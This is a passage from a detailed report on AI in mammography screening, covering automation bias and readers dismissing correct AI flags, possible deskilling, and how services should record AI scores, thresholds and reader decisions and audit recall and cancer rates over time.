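|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience reduced the effect but did not remove it. The figures compare right suggestions with wrong ones, so the 60-point gap among inexperienced radiologists includes both the help from good advice and the harm from bad advice. A wrong BI-RADS category also does not always mean a wrong recall decision, because some neighbouring categories lead to the same decision. The study used no real AI, and the researchers chose the errors, which may have differed from those a trained system makes.

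A newer British experiment used a commercial system, Lunit, and its actual mistakes. In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) had ten NHS readers assess 60 cases without AI and again six weeks later with it. Cameras tracked their eyes. The AI had missed the cancer in 14 cases. The median reader found 71% of these cancers without AI but only 39% with it.

The AI had also wrongly marked 14 normal mammograms, but readers' median specificity on these cases rose from 21% without AI to 39% with it. Readers working alone had wanted to recall nearly four in five of these healthy women, so the images were difficult for people too. The software displayed any area that scored at least 10 out of 100. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a normal mammogram on which the highest score was 35. Six readers marked something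 suspicious on it without AI, but only two did with AI. Although the AI's mark was a false positive, its score may have reassured readers.

Readers therefore recalled fewer women in both groups of cases. This is consistent with automation bias, but also with a general reluctance to recall on the second reading, whatever the AI showed. The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations because every reader worked without AI first. It could have if half the readers had started with the AI.

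In the eye-tracking results, readers made 0.44 fixations per second when the AI had missed the cancer and 0.47 when they read alone, a difference of less than one fixation over a 25-second reading. The reduced search may be part of the reason readers missed cancers, but so small a change hardly explains why detection fell by almost half. Readers may well have looked at the cancer and dismissed it because the AI had not marked it. AuntMinnieEurope's opinion piece *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?* gives the eye-tracking results too much weight when it treats the reduced search as the explanation for the missed cancers.

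Wrong flags seem to mislead experienced readers less than missing flags do. In the experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, inexperienced radiologists were much more likely than very experienced ones to follow a suggestion that was too high. A small study of brain scans, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, found a similar pattern. When the AI wrongly marked an aneurysm, a weak bulge in an artery, the share of readings rated as unremarkable fell from 63% to 23% among inexperienced readers but stayed at 63% among very experienced ones. An expert can inspect a wrong flag and reject it, but when the AI misses a lesion, the reader has to find it unprompted.

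AI advice can still make readers more accurate on average. In *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (2025), Gommers, Verboom and colleagues tracked the eye movements of 12 Dutch radiologists as they read the mammograms of 75 women with cancer and 75 without. The radiologists' AUC rose from 0.93 to 0.97 with AI. Their sensitivity rose from 81.7% to 87.2%, but this increase was just short of statistical significance.

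With AI, the radiologists spent 5.4 seconds looking at the area of the cancer instead of 4.4, and their gaze covered 9.5% of the breast instead of 11.1%. Total reading time barely changed. This narrower focus is efficient if the AI has marked the right place, but could be harmful if the cancer is somewhere else. The pattern may depend on the display and the task. In *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display*, a pilot experiment on chest X-rays, readers took longer and looked at more of the lungs when the AI's boxes were on the screen.

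### Dismissing right advice

Algorithmic aversion is the tendency to reject a machine's advice when it is right. *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, a joint statement by five radiology societies, lists both it and automation bias as risks. The same reader can have both, believing the AI when it finds nothing and doubting it when it finds something.

A French experiment is particularly useful because its readers sometimes did not know whether the advice came from a machine. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues, 2026) used the mammograms of 220 women, 85 of whom had cancer. Either a radiologist or an AI system, Breast-SlimView, read each examination first and drew boxes around suspicious areas. Four other radiologists then made the final decision with those boxes in view. All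 the boxes looked alike, but for a random half of the cases the researchers told the second readers whether a radiologist or the AI had drawn them. One of the researchers works for the company that makes the software.

Each second reader judged both breasts of every woman, which gave 1,760 readings.

| First read | Readings | Changed by the second reader |
|---|---|---|
| Found the cancer | 316 | 13 dismissed |
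| Missed the cancer | 52 | 20 found |
| Flagged a breast without cancer | 394 | 193 dismissed |
| Cleared a breast without cancer | 998 | 55 flagged |

Second readers corrected 213 errors and introduced 68, so they were worth having, but they left more than half of the first readers' errors uncorrected.

The second readers dismissed 13 correct detections, all from the AI and none from a colleague. If about half of the cancers had an AI first read, as the random assignment intended, they rejected roughly 8% of the AI's correct detections. Most of the 13 were small masses or subtle asymmetries, and in some cases the AI had also marked a harmless area in the other breast, which may have made it less believable. In six of the 13, the second reader had not been told the source of the box, so prejudice against AI can't be the whole explanation. ScreenTrustCAD's panel likewise gave the AI's flags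 less weight than a colleague's.

The second readers were also better at correcting the AI's mistakes than those of human first readers. After accounting for whether the first read was correct, the odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high when the AI had read first as when a human had. Sossavi and colleagues interpret this as greater scrutiny of the AI, though part of the difference may be that the AI's errors were easier to recognise. Second readers dismissed 63% of the AI's false alarms about large, benign calcium deposits but only 21% of those about benign masses.

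This scrutiny did not make up for the AI's larger number of mistakes. Final accuracy was lower after an AI first read (80.8%) than after a human one (85.0%), mainly because the AI had flagged more healthy breasts.

### When a human decision costs accuracy

A clinician with the final say improves on the AI only by rejecting its wrong advice more often than its right advice. General scepticism does not achieve this, because a reader who rejects three quarters of all flags at random will dismiss three quarters of the false alarms and also three quarters of the cancers the AI flagged.

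The AIMS figures allow a rough test of this. For cancers found at the screen, arbitrators did far better than chance. They lost 13 of these cancers, whereas rejecting 74% of flags at random would have lost about 245. For later cancers, they did no better than chance. They spared about 29 healthy women a recall for each later cancer whose flag they rejected, compared with about 30 if they had rejected flags at random.

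The arbitrators therefore kept nearly all of the benefit on cancers that people can already see, but lost almost all of the AI's possible advantage on cancers that people cannot see. They were not necessarily wrong to reject the flags. Overall, they spared 2,307 women an unnecessary recall and rejected 93 correct flags, or about 25 women spared for each correct flag rejected. The ratio rises to about 40 without the 36 flags that marked the wrong place and might not have led a clinic to the cancer. A programme has to decide whether 40 unnecessary recalls are too many for one cancer found perhaps two or three years earlier.

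Negative advice can also make an arbitrator less accurate. In *Using deep learning to assist readers during the arbitration process*, Kerschke, Weigel and colleagues (2021) applied an older version of Transpara to the images of 2,257 women whom a German screening unit had recalled. If the unit had dropped every finding to which the software gave no score, it would have avoided 30% of the false-positive recalls but also dropped 17 of 295 malignant findings. No reader saw the scores, so these figures show what would have happened if the unit had always followed the software. An arbitrator who ignored it would have kept the 17 malignant findings and all of the unnecessary recalls. To do better than either, she would have had to recognise which unscored findings were cancers without help from the software.

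These results partly support Green's doubt that people can tell when an algorithm is wrong. Clinicians in these experiments could often tell when the AI had marked something harmless, but they were much less reliable when it had missed a cancer or marked a very faint one.

### Loss of skill

An experiment lasting a few weeks cannot show how years of AI advice affect a reader's own ability. The best-known evidence on this comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look in the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that had introduced AI to highlight possible growths. They looked only at examinations done without AI, in the three months before its introduction and the three months after.

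Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 patients after, a fall of 6 percentage points (confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The size and speed of the change are surprising because the doctors were experienced.

The study compared two periods and did not randomly assign doctors to use AI or not. The patients differed between the periods, and other conditions at the centres, such as workload, could have changed too. There was no comparison group of doctors who never had AI, so nobody can tell whether detection would have fallen among such doctors as well. Even if AI caused the fall, the doctors may have kept their skill but put less effort into examinations without AI once they were used to its help, and that could reverse quickly.

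The figures do not apply to mammography, because readers have still images and can return to any part of them, though the same mechanism might apply. In a programme that relies on one reader and the AI, any loss of skill would matter whenever the AI was unavailable or had become less accurate without anyone noticing. The same method would work in breast screening, preferably with a comparison group. Readers would assess one test set before the programme introduced AI and a similar set after a year of use, both times without AI.

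Trainees are a separate concern because they may never develop the skill. AuntMinnie quotes an editorial on the British experiment by Paola Clauser of the Medical University of Vienna, who asks for particular care in preparing young radiologists and for research on how automation bias affects learning.

### Remedies in the reading procedure

Experimental results support both telling readers where an opinion came from and showing them how certain the AI is. Other practices or proposals include reading before the AI output appears, requiring readers to give reasons, training them and limiting their reading time, but the mammography experiments described above did not compare any of these with an alternative.

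The French team randomised whether second readers knew if a person or the AI had read the examination first. Second readers corrected an error in 19.1% of examinations when they knew and 13.6% when they did not. Disclosure requires almost no resources, and in most programmes readers would know anyway. Seven of the 13 dismissals of correct AI flags still occurred with disclosure.

Showing the AI's uncertainty has produced a larger effect, but the result is hard to judge. *Can an Emerging AI Framework Reduce Potential Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) describes a test of such a display by a team including Manisha Bahl of Harvard Medical School. The display sorts examinations into three zones: one where the AI's positive result is reliable, one where its negative result is reliable, and one where the display advises radiologists to rely on their own assessment. Mean sensitivity was 95% with this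 display, 73.3% with ordinary AI and 61.7% without AI. Specificity and AUC did not differ significantly.

The team presented these results at a conference in late 2026, and Hall's account does not give the number of readers or cases. About a third of the women whom unaided readers cleared had cancer, so the test set must have contained a very high proportion of cancers. Sensitivity rose by 33 points with no clear improvement in AUC, which is odd and may mean that readers became more willing to recall women, not better at recognising cancer. Bahl called for larger studies. The display also depends on the AI to identify its own unreliable cases. If the AI misses a cancer with high confidence, the reader sees a reassuring zone, which could make automation bias worse.

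Reading the images before seeing the AI's output is a common precaution, and both MASAI and PRAIM used a form of it. It should protect against a false all-clear, because a reader who has already found something has to abandon her own finding to follow the AI. It is less likely to prevent readers from rejecting a correct flag, and might even entrench a first opinion. The AIMS arbitrators looked at the images first and still rejected three quarters of the correct flags for later cancers, but the effect of the order is unknown because there was no group that saw the AI's boxes from the start. In RSNA's *AI Helps Radiologists Spot More Lesions in Mammograms* (2025), Jessie Gommers said that her team was running experiments on whether to show AI information immediately or on request. A service that requires readers to look at the images first must also store the order of the reads to know whether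 they did.

Requiring clinicians to give a reason for each override is proposed mostly for accountability. It could discourage them from carelessly dismissing correct flags, and the reasons might reveal a recurring fault in the software. But if only disagreement needs an explanation, agreeing with the AI becomes quicker, which would encourage automation bias in busy readers. Requiring reasons for agreement too would be fairer but is hardly practical when over 95% of women get a normal result.

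In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, trainee radiologists explained why they had revised an assessment after seeing AI output. When they changed the category, some said the AI had pointed out a finding they had overlooked, and others said they trusted it more than their own first judgement. When they changed only their confidence, the main reason was trust in the AI. Readers who change the category because of an overlooked finding look at the images again, while those who change it out of trust may not. A record of the reader's reason could distinguish these cases, but a record that the reader agreed with the AI would not.

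Almost everyone recommends training, but there is little evidence about what it should contain. The AIMS arbitrators watched a ten-minute video from the vendor and studied 100 cases that showed the AI's decision and the true outcome. Many still wanted more training and feedback on when to trust the system. The second readers in France received a page on the AI's accuracy and common failures. Neither study had an untrained group for comparison. The German experiment is a warning, because its radiologists began with ten correct suggestions, as a vendor might begin a demonstration. Training that includes the AI's typical misses would give readers a more accurate idea of when to doubt it.

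A limit on reading time could set a minimum number of seconds for each examination or a maximum length for a session. A minimum would prevent the fastest approvals, but time is a poor measure of attention. The Dutch radiologists took about 30 seconds with or without AI, but looked at less of the breast with it. A shorter session might reduce fatigue, though none of these experiments varied session length. In the British experiment, median reading time rose with the number of AI marks, from 25 seconds with none to 34 seconds with four or more.

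Taib and colleagues recommend choosing thresholds that minimise missed cancers, because readers can dismiss false marks. They also want to avoid adding marks, which slow readers down. These aims conflict, because lowering a given model's threshold reduces missed cancers but adds marks, so only a better model would satisfy both.

In *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026), Clauser warns that experienced radiologists who are used to good performance might overlook a change after an update to the AI or the X-ray machine. She therefore recommends that each institution regularly test its AI on a separate set of mammograms that represents the women it screens.

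## What the record of a decision must contain

A test set can show that an AI system's behaviour has changed, but a service needs records to find out which women the change affected. The decision record stores what the AI and each reader concluded about one examination, and when. The configuration record is a dated list of every AI version and threshold used at a site. A service adds a decision record for every woman it screens but may change the configuration only a few times a year.

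### Joining the two records

Each entry in the configuration record has a start time and an end time. To find the threshold that applied to a woman, the service looks for the entry that covers the time when the AI analysed her images. Using the time when a radiologist read them can give the wrong threshold. In the London test by Kelly and colleagues, the AI usually finished within minutes, while the first human read typically came about two days later. The AI scored 3,726 examinations at the busier service in the final four weeks, so at any time more than 250 women there probably had an AI result but no human opinion. If the threshold changed, matching the records by reading time would assign all these women to the wrong one.

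Some software may apply the threshold only when a reader opens the images, so the reading time determines which threshold applied. Copying the threshold and the configuration entry number into each decision record is therefore safer. The times then serve as a check, because a mismatch would suggest a wrong clock or an unrecorded change. The clocks on the AI server and the reading stations must agree, and each time needs a time zone because one hour occurs twice when the clocks go back in autumn.

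### The fields of a decision record

The closest published models are two specifications from Integrating the Healthcare Enterprise (IHE), which sets out how hospital computer systems should exchange data. IHE's *AI Results (AIR)* (2022) covers how software stores its findings, and IHE's *AI Result Assessment for Imaging (AIRA)* (2025) covers how a hospital stores a person's judgement of them. Both are versions for trial use, and they bind only products whose makers claim to follow them. Neither covers everything a screening service needs, so the last column of the table shows whether each field is specified in published work or inferred from the ways screening with AI has gone wrong.

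| Field | Question it answers | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Examination identifier | Which images and decisions belong together? | Expected by IHE |
| X-ray machine and its software version | Could a change in the images have changed the score? | Inferred from the Scottish machine upgrade |
| AI manufacturer, product, version and device identifier | Which software produced the result? | Required by IHE |
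| Time of the AI analysis | Which configuration applied? | Recommended by Shojaei and colleagues |
| Raw score | How close was the result to the threshold? | Recommended by Shojaei and colleagues |
| Threshold | Why did this score lead to a flag, or to none? | Inferred from the London threshold change |
| Flag and marked areas | What did the AI find, and where? | Format set by IHE |
| Processing status and cause of any failure | Did the AI clear the woman, or never assess her? | Inferred from the Scottish IT fault |
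| Each reader's opinion and its time | What did each person conclude, and in what order? | Inferred from the reader experiments |
| Time when each reader first saw the AI's output | Was the opinion independent of the AI? | Display log recommended by IHE |
| Arbitration result and reason | Why did people uphold or dismiss a suspicion? | Inferred from the dismissed flags in live studies |
| Final decision and responsible person | Who decided, and what? | IHE requires a named assessor of the AI's result, but does not cover the recall decision |

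Processing failures are common enough to need their own field in the decision record. The reading totals reported by Kelly and colleagues imply that Google's system could not process the images of about 7% of women, who would still have needed a second human reader. IHE expects software to store a negative result, so that a radiologist can tell "nothing found" from "not analysed". But it expects the status of a failed or unattempted analysis to be kept in a separate work list, which hospitals do not usually store for long. Once the hospital deletes that list, nobody can explain why a woman has no AI result. A screening service should therefore copy the status into the decision record.

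The time a reader saw the AI's output is harder to interpret. IHE strongly recommends an audit log of when and where systems display AI results. If the log shows that the reader entered an opinion before the marks appeared, the opinion was independent. If the marks appeared first, the reader may have followed them, ignored them or never looked at them.

A label such as "accepted" cannot replace the reader's own opinion. The assessment specification has labels for results that a person accepted, modified, rejected, added or was unable to assess, and for results that nobody assessed. When a hospital uses it to monitor performance, people document the errors, and IHE allows every other result to be counted as accepted automatically. "Accepted" can then mean either that a radiologist agreed or that nobody objected. Most screening results are normal, so the service would have a good record of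 disagreements but almost no information about agreement, where automation bias would occur.

Screening also involves more people than the specification's single responsible assessor. If several people assess a result in turn, each replaces the previous one as the person responsible. A screening service has to keep every earlier opinion too, or it will have no record of whom the arbitrator overruled.

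### Why a flag needs its score and threshold

Suppose that a service used a threshold *t*, stored only the flags and later wants to know what another threshold, *u*, would have done.

- If *u* is higher than *t*, every woman without a flag would still have none, but the service cannot tell which of the flagged women would have kept theirs.
- If *u* is lower than *t*, every flagged woman would still have a flag, but the service cannot tell which of the others would have gained one.

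If the AI flagged 600 of 10,000 women and the service stored the flags but not the scores, the service cannot tell which of the 600 would still be flagged at a higher threshold, or which of the other 9,400 would be flagged at a lower one. After a missed cancer, people will usually ask about a lower threshold, where stored flags are least useful. If the service did not keep the original threshold either, it cannot tell whether the threshold people ask about is higher or lower than the one it used.

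The service could run the software on the stored images again, but only if the same version still exists. The makers of Vara updated it ten times in about twenty months. Shojaei and colleagues list a duty to preserve the system's state while a serious incident is investigated, but the investigation of an interval cancer may begin years after an update has replaced the version used.

Not every product supplies a score. The evaluation plan for GEMINI, the Scottish study by de Vries and colleagues, describes Mia as giving a yes-or-no recall decision at each of six preset thresholds. The continuous score was "not a standard output", and the team had to export it in a separate file. If Mia flagged a woman at threshold 2 but not at the stricter threshold 1, her score lay between the two. A service that stored the decisions at all six thresholds could compare those thresholds, but could not test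 one in between.

Even with a complete set of scores, the service can compare thresholds only within one version of the AI, because a score of 0.6 may not mean the same in the next version. Google's system also applies the threshold to the areas it marks. The service can therefore tell from a score that a lower threshold would have flagged a woman, but not which area the AI would have shown the reader or whether the reader would have believed it.

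### What a configuration entry needs

A configuration entry should identify the site, the AI product and version, the X-ray machines and their software versions, and the entry's start and end times. It should list every threshold and its purpose, because one installation can use several, as in GEMINI. The entry should also state the arbitration rule, since the AIMS experiment found that the same AI can affect recalls differently under different rules.

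Shojaei and colleagues recommend recording who approved a change of threshold and what checks they made. Events in Scotland and London suggest that the record should also give the reason for the change. In Scotland, the vendor raised the threshold to compensate for the machine upgrade. If the machine's maker later reversed the upgrade's effect on the scores, the service would have to lower the threshold again. If it had recorded only the date and the two values, it might not realise this and could miss cancers.

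The record should name whoever approved the change, so that readers can tell whether someone with clinical responsibility accepted the new balance between missed cancers and unnecessary recalls. Without the name, they could not tell a technician's correction of a typing error from a deliberate decision to recall fewer women. The record should also include changes a service considered but did not make, such as the new thresholds Mia's vendor recommended before GEMINI.

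If an entry includes the recall rate expected from testing and the data behind it, the next person to adjust the threshold can compare that rate with what happened and see whether the earlier method worked at that site. The entry should also record what the test could not establish. A test on a few weeks of examinations can predict how many women the AI will flag, but it usually contains too few cancers to predict how many the AI will miss.

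### An invented examination

The service, people and figures in this example are fictional. The service has one X-ray machine and an AI system that replaces the second reader and scores examinations from 0 to 1. The first reader gives an opinion without seeing the AI's output, and disagreements go to arbitration. Each configuration entry applies until the next one starts.

| Configuration record (invented) | Entry 41 | Entry 42 | Entry 43 |
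|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 12 January 2026, 07:00 | 23 February 2026, 07:00 | 2 March 2026, 07:00 |
| AI version | 3.2.1 | 3.2.1 | 3.2.1 |
| Threshold | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.60 |
| X-ray machine software | 5.1 | 5.2 | 5.2 |
| Reason | New AI version | Routine machine upgrade | Fewer flags since the machine upgrade |
| Approver | Dr Moss, clinical lead | Equipment manager | Dr Moss, clinical lead |
| Test results | AI flags 6.1% of women | Image quality satisfactory, no test of the AI | Of 400 women since the upgrade, 13 flagged at 0.68 and 24 at 0.60 |

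A week after the threshold changed, a woman attends for screening.

| Decision record (invented) | Entry |
|---|---|
| Examination | EX-20417, 9 March 2026, 09:12 |
| X-ray machine | Room 1, software 5.2 |
| AI analysis | Version 3.2.1, started 9 March, 09:31, completed |
| Score and threshold | 0.64 and 0.60, configuration entry 43 |
| AI result | Flag, with one marked area in the left breast |
| First reader | Dr Lund, no recall, 11 March, 10:05 |
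| AI output shown to first reader | No |
| AI output shown to arbitrators | 12 March, 14:02 |
| Arbitration | Dr Okafor and Dr Reid, recall, because the marked area has changed since her last mammogram |
| Final decision | Recall, 12 March, 14:06, Dr Okafor responsible |

Together, the two records explain why the woman was recalled. Dr Lund found nothing and had not seen the AI's output. The AI flagged her case only because the threshold was 0.60. If the threshold had still been 0.68, as it was until 2 March, nobody would have questioned Dr Lund's opinion at that score, and the woman would have had a normal result. The old threshold was not necessarily too high before the machine upgrade, because her score might have been above 0.68 then.

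The scores also help the service find other women who may have been affected. In the week between the machine upgrade and the new threshold, 11 women scored at least 0.60 but less than 0.68. The service can identify them and ask a second person to read their images. If it had stored only flags, it would have had to consider all 387 women the AI had not flagged.

One of the 11 attended on Friday 27 February. The AI analysed her images at 16:10 that day, scored them 0.64 and raised no flag. Dr Lund read them on Monday 2 March at 10:00, three hours after the threshold had changed. An auditor who used the reading time would wrongly conclude that the threshold was 0.60 and that the AI had failed to flag her images. Using the analysis time, the auditor would find the right entry, number 42, and the real problem, that nobody had tested the AI after the machine upgrade.

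### Standard formats

Hospitals store and exchange medical images in a standard format called DICOM, which also includes structured reports that hold findings as coded, searchable entries. IHE requires software to use these reports for findings, measurements and locations, and to name its manufacturer, model, version and device identifier. It suggests a new device identifier after every update, so a change should be visible even if the vendor keeps the same version number.

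The threshold is missing from that list. IHE acknowledges that software may have internal thresholds and that hospitals may add their own for what they display or report, but it does not require the result to include either. It also says that how to express an AI system's confidence is still being researched. A vendor could add a score and a threshold to a structured report, but another company's software might not recognise them. A screening programme should therefore specify where vendors put these values and what they call them.

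DICOM also distinguishes the time the analysis started from the time the software created the report, which may be later. If the threshold changes between the two times, only the start time can be safely matched with the configuration record.

How a vendor delivers the AI's marks affects what readers can record about them. If each mark is a separate coded entry, a radiologist can accept one and reject another. Some software supplies a PDF or a picture with the marks already drawn on it, which under IHE readers can accept or reject only as a whole. In the AIMS experiment, the AI sometimes boxed both the cancer and a harmless area, and a single "accepted" or "rejected" would not show which box the arbitrators agreed with.

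Shared formats make it possible to compare hospitals. The *Assess AI Ingest Specification* (Bialecki, 2024) sets out how hospitals send AI results to an American College of Radiology registry. The registry supports structured reports based on the IHE model and collects information about the reporting physician. It takes only final reports, so it can compare the AI's result with the radiologist's final opinion but not with one formed before the radiologist saw the AI's output. The specification went through eight numbered versions between 1 July and 12 September 2024, so a service that sends data to such a registry should record which version it used.

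No single specification covers the whole record. A diagram by Kämmerer (2026), of the imaging software company VISUS Health IT, combines seven specifications in one AI-assisted reporting workflow. A hospital that asks a vendor only for standard AI results might get a searchable score but have no standard way to store what the radiologist did with it.

### Protecting and keeping the entries

A decision record is weak evidence if people can rewrite it after learning that a woman has cancer. Append-only storage prevents this because people can add entries but not change existing ones. If a reader selects the wrong breast, the correction is a new entry that refers to the old one. Similarly, under the assessment specification, when a radiologist rejects an AI result, the archive hides it from ordinary clinical use, but authorised users can still retrieve it.

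Hiding an entry does not stop an administrator from altering it. A service can make alterations detectable by storing a fingerprint with each entry, a short code that depends on that entry and on the previous fingerprint:

*h*ₙ = *H*(entryₙ, *h*ₙ₋₁)

Here *H* is a function that gives a completely different fingerprint if anyone changes even one character. Altering an old entry would therefore change its fingerprint and every later one. An administrator with control of the whole log could recalculate them all, so a separate organisation should regularly receive a copy of the latest fingerprint. This method is common in computer security, but the IHE specifications do not require it.

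The rules for who can view records should differ from the rules for who can change settings. Mammogram readers need the AI's current result, while a quality team also needs the rejected ones. IHE suggests that a hospital might restrict unassessed results to the department that took the images, so that other doctors do not act on a mark that no radiologist has checked. Very few people should be able to enter a new threshold, and at least one other person should have to approve it.

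The legal minimum of six months for logs is much too short for either record. Kelly and colleagues needed 39 months of follow-up to include interval cancers and cancers found at the next screen, because women do not always attend exactly three years later. A decision record has to last at least that long, plus the time hospitals take to report the cancers.

IHE leaves retention to local policy but suggests criteria, including whether a result was above or below a threshold for confidence or severity. In screening, a rule that deleted low results would destroy most of the evidence about cancers the AI missed. Deleting configuration entries by age would also be a mistake. If a threshold from 2026 is still in force in 2030, the service will need the 2026 entry until at least 2033 to explain the decisions made in 2030.

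### Screening software and paper worksheets

English screening services could not have kept this record automatically when the AIMS team tested Google's system. The National Breast Screening System, the software that manages screening appointments and results, could not automatically receive the AI's results. Only the transfer of data to the AI was automated. A relay at each site searched the screening system for new clinic lists, fetched the women's images, replaced their identifying details with codes and sent the images to the AI in the cloud.

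Most of the services that Kelly and colleagues interviewed also relied on paper worksheets, which readers used to see which step an examination needed next. A worksheet can hold an opinion and a signature, but nobody can search it alongside the AI's scores until someone types in or scans its contents. Copying by hand also introduces errors, and the time on the worksheet may be when someone copied the decision rather than when the decision was made.

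Kelly and colleagues recommend moving entirely to digital records and standardising the data, which they expect to require extensive investment. Before services gave up the worksheets, a digital system would need its own check that each woman received the right result, such as comparing the final decision with her letter.

Scotland's screening software was further ahead, because under the GEMINI plan a local gateway returned Mia's yes-or-no result to the national screening system for every eligible woman. But the parts of a decision were still stored in several places. The image archive received Mia's results only for women Mia had flagged. The scores and the details of the X-ray machine were in an exported file, and the senior readers entered their reviews in a copy of a spreadsheet. An administrator then sent both files to a secure research environment. This can work for a study of 10,889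 women with its own staff, but in a permanent service every manual transfer could lose an entry or attach it to the wrong woman.

### The costs of logging

Storage is the smallest cost. If a service screens 25,000 women a year and each decision record takes up 20 kilobytes, a generous allowance for text and coordinates, a year of records would occupy half a gigabyte. The images would need at least 1.2 terabytes before compression, even if each had only 3,000 × 2,000 pixels, the minimum Google's system requires. Connecting the AI, the image archive and the screening software would cost far more.

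It is practical to ask readers for a reason each time they dismiss an AI flag. In GEMINI, senior readers dismissed 1,290 flags. If choosing a reason from a list takes ten seconds, giving reasons for all these dismissals would have taken about three and a half hours over the whole study. Giving reasons for both readers' opinions on every woman would have taken about 60 hours. Asking only at dismissals makes agreeing with the AI slightly quicker than disagreeing, but asking for reasons in a small random sample of agreements as well would reduce that difference and add little time.

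Staff monitoring is a more serious objection. A log that shows whether readers worked independently also shows how quickly each one reads and how often each one overrules the AI. Managers could use the reading times to press slow readers to speed up. Readers who expect blame for dismissing a flag that turns out to be cancer might start accepting doubtful flags, and more healthy women would be recalled. Before it starts logging, a service should decide who may see figures for individuals and for what purpose, and staff should have a say in those rules.

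Replacing names with codes helps, but it does not make readers anonymous. When Kelly and colleagues grouped examinations by reader for their statistics, they limited the number of examinations in each group to avoid identifying people who read unusually many. In a service with four readers, colleagues could probably recognise each other just from the days they worked. For routine monitoring, a service can use figures for the whole team and keep the list linking codes to names separately, for when it has a specific reason to examine one person's decisions.

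Women's privacy raises a similar conflict. The AI vendor does not need a woman's name, but the service must keep the key that links the vendor's code to her examination, or it could not connect a score with a later cancer. Kelly and colleagues also want programmes to record ethnicity more completely, to check whether AI works equally well for different groups. To limit the number of copies it must protect, the service can leave such details out of individual decision records and let authorised analysts look them up through the examination identifier.

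A screening service depends on its vendor for the AI's score and software version. Vendors may want to withhold scores because readers could mistake them for probabilities of cancer and competitors could use them to study the product. A vendor can address the first concern by storing the score without showing it to readers. The second is a poor reason to leave a programme unable to examine its own decisions, and a contract can forbid other uses of the data.

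The vendor of cloud software can replace a model on its own servers without installing anything at the hospital, so it might update the system without telling the service. A contract should therefore require notice before each update, the exact version in every result, and a score for every examination, including those without a flag. The service can also send the same few stored examinations to the AI every morning and compare the scores with the previous day's. If the scores change, the software or its settings have probably changed, even if the version number is the same. This test cannot detect a change in the X-ray machines because it reuses old images.

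## Auditing a deployed system from its records

A daily test on stored images can show that the software has changed, but a service needs live results to tell whether women are worse off. An audit compares those results with what the service expected. The service can count missing AI results the same day, but a full count of interval cancers takes more than three years.

### How soon each measure can warn

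| Measure | Earliest useful warning | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Examinations without an AI result | Same day | Whether the other results are right |
| AI flag rate | Days | Whether the flagged women have cancer |
| Recall and arbitration rates | Weeks | Whether the extra or missing recalls matter |
| Cancer detection rate and positive predictive value of recall | Months | How many cancers everyone missed |
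| Interval cancer rate | Years | Whether the AI, the readers or neither was at fault |

The first check is whether every examination has an AI result. Ambinder, Paulbeck and colleagues (2026), in *Real-world performance of a Food and Drug Administration–approved artificial intelligence tool*, audited seven months of live screening at Johns Hopkins, an American hospital group. One radiologist reads each mammogram there with the software Transpara. The audit excluded 2,871 of 27,298 examinations (10.5%), mainly because the AI results were unavailable for technical reasons. A steady 10% without results may be normal for a site, but a sudden rise on one X-ray machine probably means a fault.

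The AI flag rate is the next thing to check, because it can be calculated without any human decision. If a service screens 200 women a day and the AI usually flags 11% of them, chance alone would very rarely take the daily rate above about 18%. After the machine upgrade in Scotland raised Mia's flag rate, the lowest monthly rate was 23.8%, so a daily check would almost certainly have caught the increase on the first full day.

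A service can calculate its recall rate as soon as readers and arbitrators have made their decisions. Under the *NHS Breast screening programme screening standards*, each quarter's provisional recall figures come out six weeks after the quarter ends, so a fault that began on the first day of a quarter would first appear in them about 19 weeks later. A service that wants a warning within a few weeks therefore has to use its own records.

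Cancer detection takes longer to measure because recalled women need further tests. English services produce provisional detection figures every six months, after a two-month delay. Once a year, they also report the positive predictive value of recall, which is the percentage of recalled women who have cancer. It should be at least 8% for first screens and 24% for later ones. In the German study by Eisemann and colleagues, the adjusted value was 17.9% with AI and 14.9% without. A higher value is an improvement only if the number of cancers found has not fallen, because a service can also raise it by recalling only the most obvious cases.

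Interval cancers are the most direct evidence of missed disease, but they take the longest to appear. Under English standards, a service should have fewer than 0.65 invasive interval cancers per 1,000 women in the first year after a screen, 1.40 in the second and 1.65 in the third, so the earliest figures are also the smallest. The standards warn that a single service's figures are unlikely to be meaningful with less than three years of data. If a service screens 50,000 women a year and three in every 1,000 have an interval cancer, it would expect 150 from one year's screening. An increase to 165 would be well within the range expected from chance alone, roughly 126 to 174.

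### Weekly limits on the recall rate

A service needs to know how much its recall rate varies by chance before it can tell that something has changed. *How Do Radiologists Currently Monitor AI in Radiology*, an interview study, describes a proposal to borrow statistical process control from manufacturing. The service would set limits around the normal rate and investigate any result outside them.

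Suppose a first reader's recall rate is normally 4.7%, as it was at both London services in the last weeks of silent running, and the service reads 1,000 examinations a week. The standard error is how far one week's rate typically falls from the long-run rate by chance alone.

- Standard error: √(0.047 × 0.953 / 1,000) ≈ 0.67 percentage points
- Lower limit: 4.7% − 3 × 0.67 ≈ 2.7%
- Upper limit: 4.7% + 3 × 0.67 ≈ 6.7%

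If the recall rate jumped to 10%, the service would recall about 100 women a week, above the limit of 67, and would almost certainly notice within a week. A rise to 6% is much harder to detect. Each week would have only about a 16% chance of crossing the limit, so detection would take six weeks on average. Combining four weeks of data narrows the limits to 3.7% and 5.7%, and a rise to 6% would then have a nearly 80% chance of crossing the upper limit.

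The lower limit is just as important, because a fall in recalls can look like greater efficiency when readers are trusting low AI scores too much.

Limits of three standard errors on a single rate at a single site cause about one false alarm every 370 weeks, or seven years. A programme that watched 20 rates would have one roughly every 18 weeks. If it used limits of two standard errors, it would have almost one a week, and staff would soon ignore the alarms.

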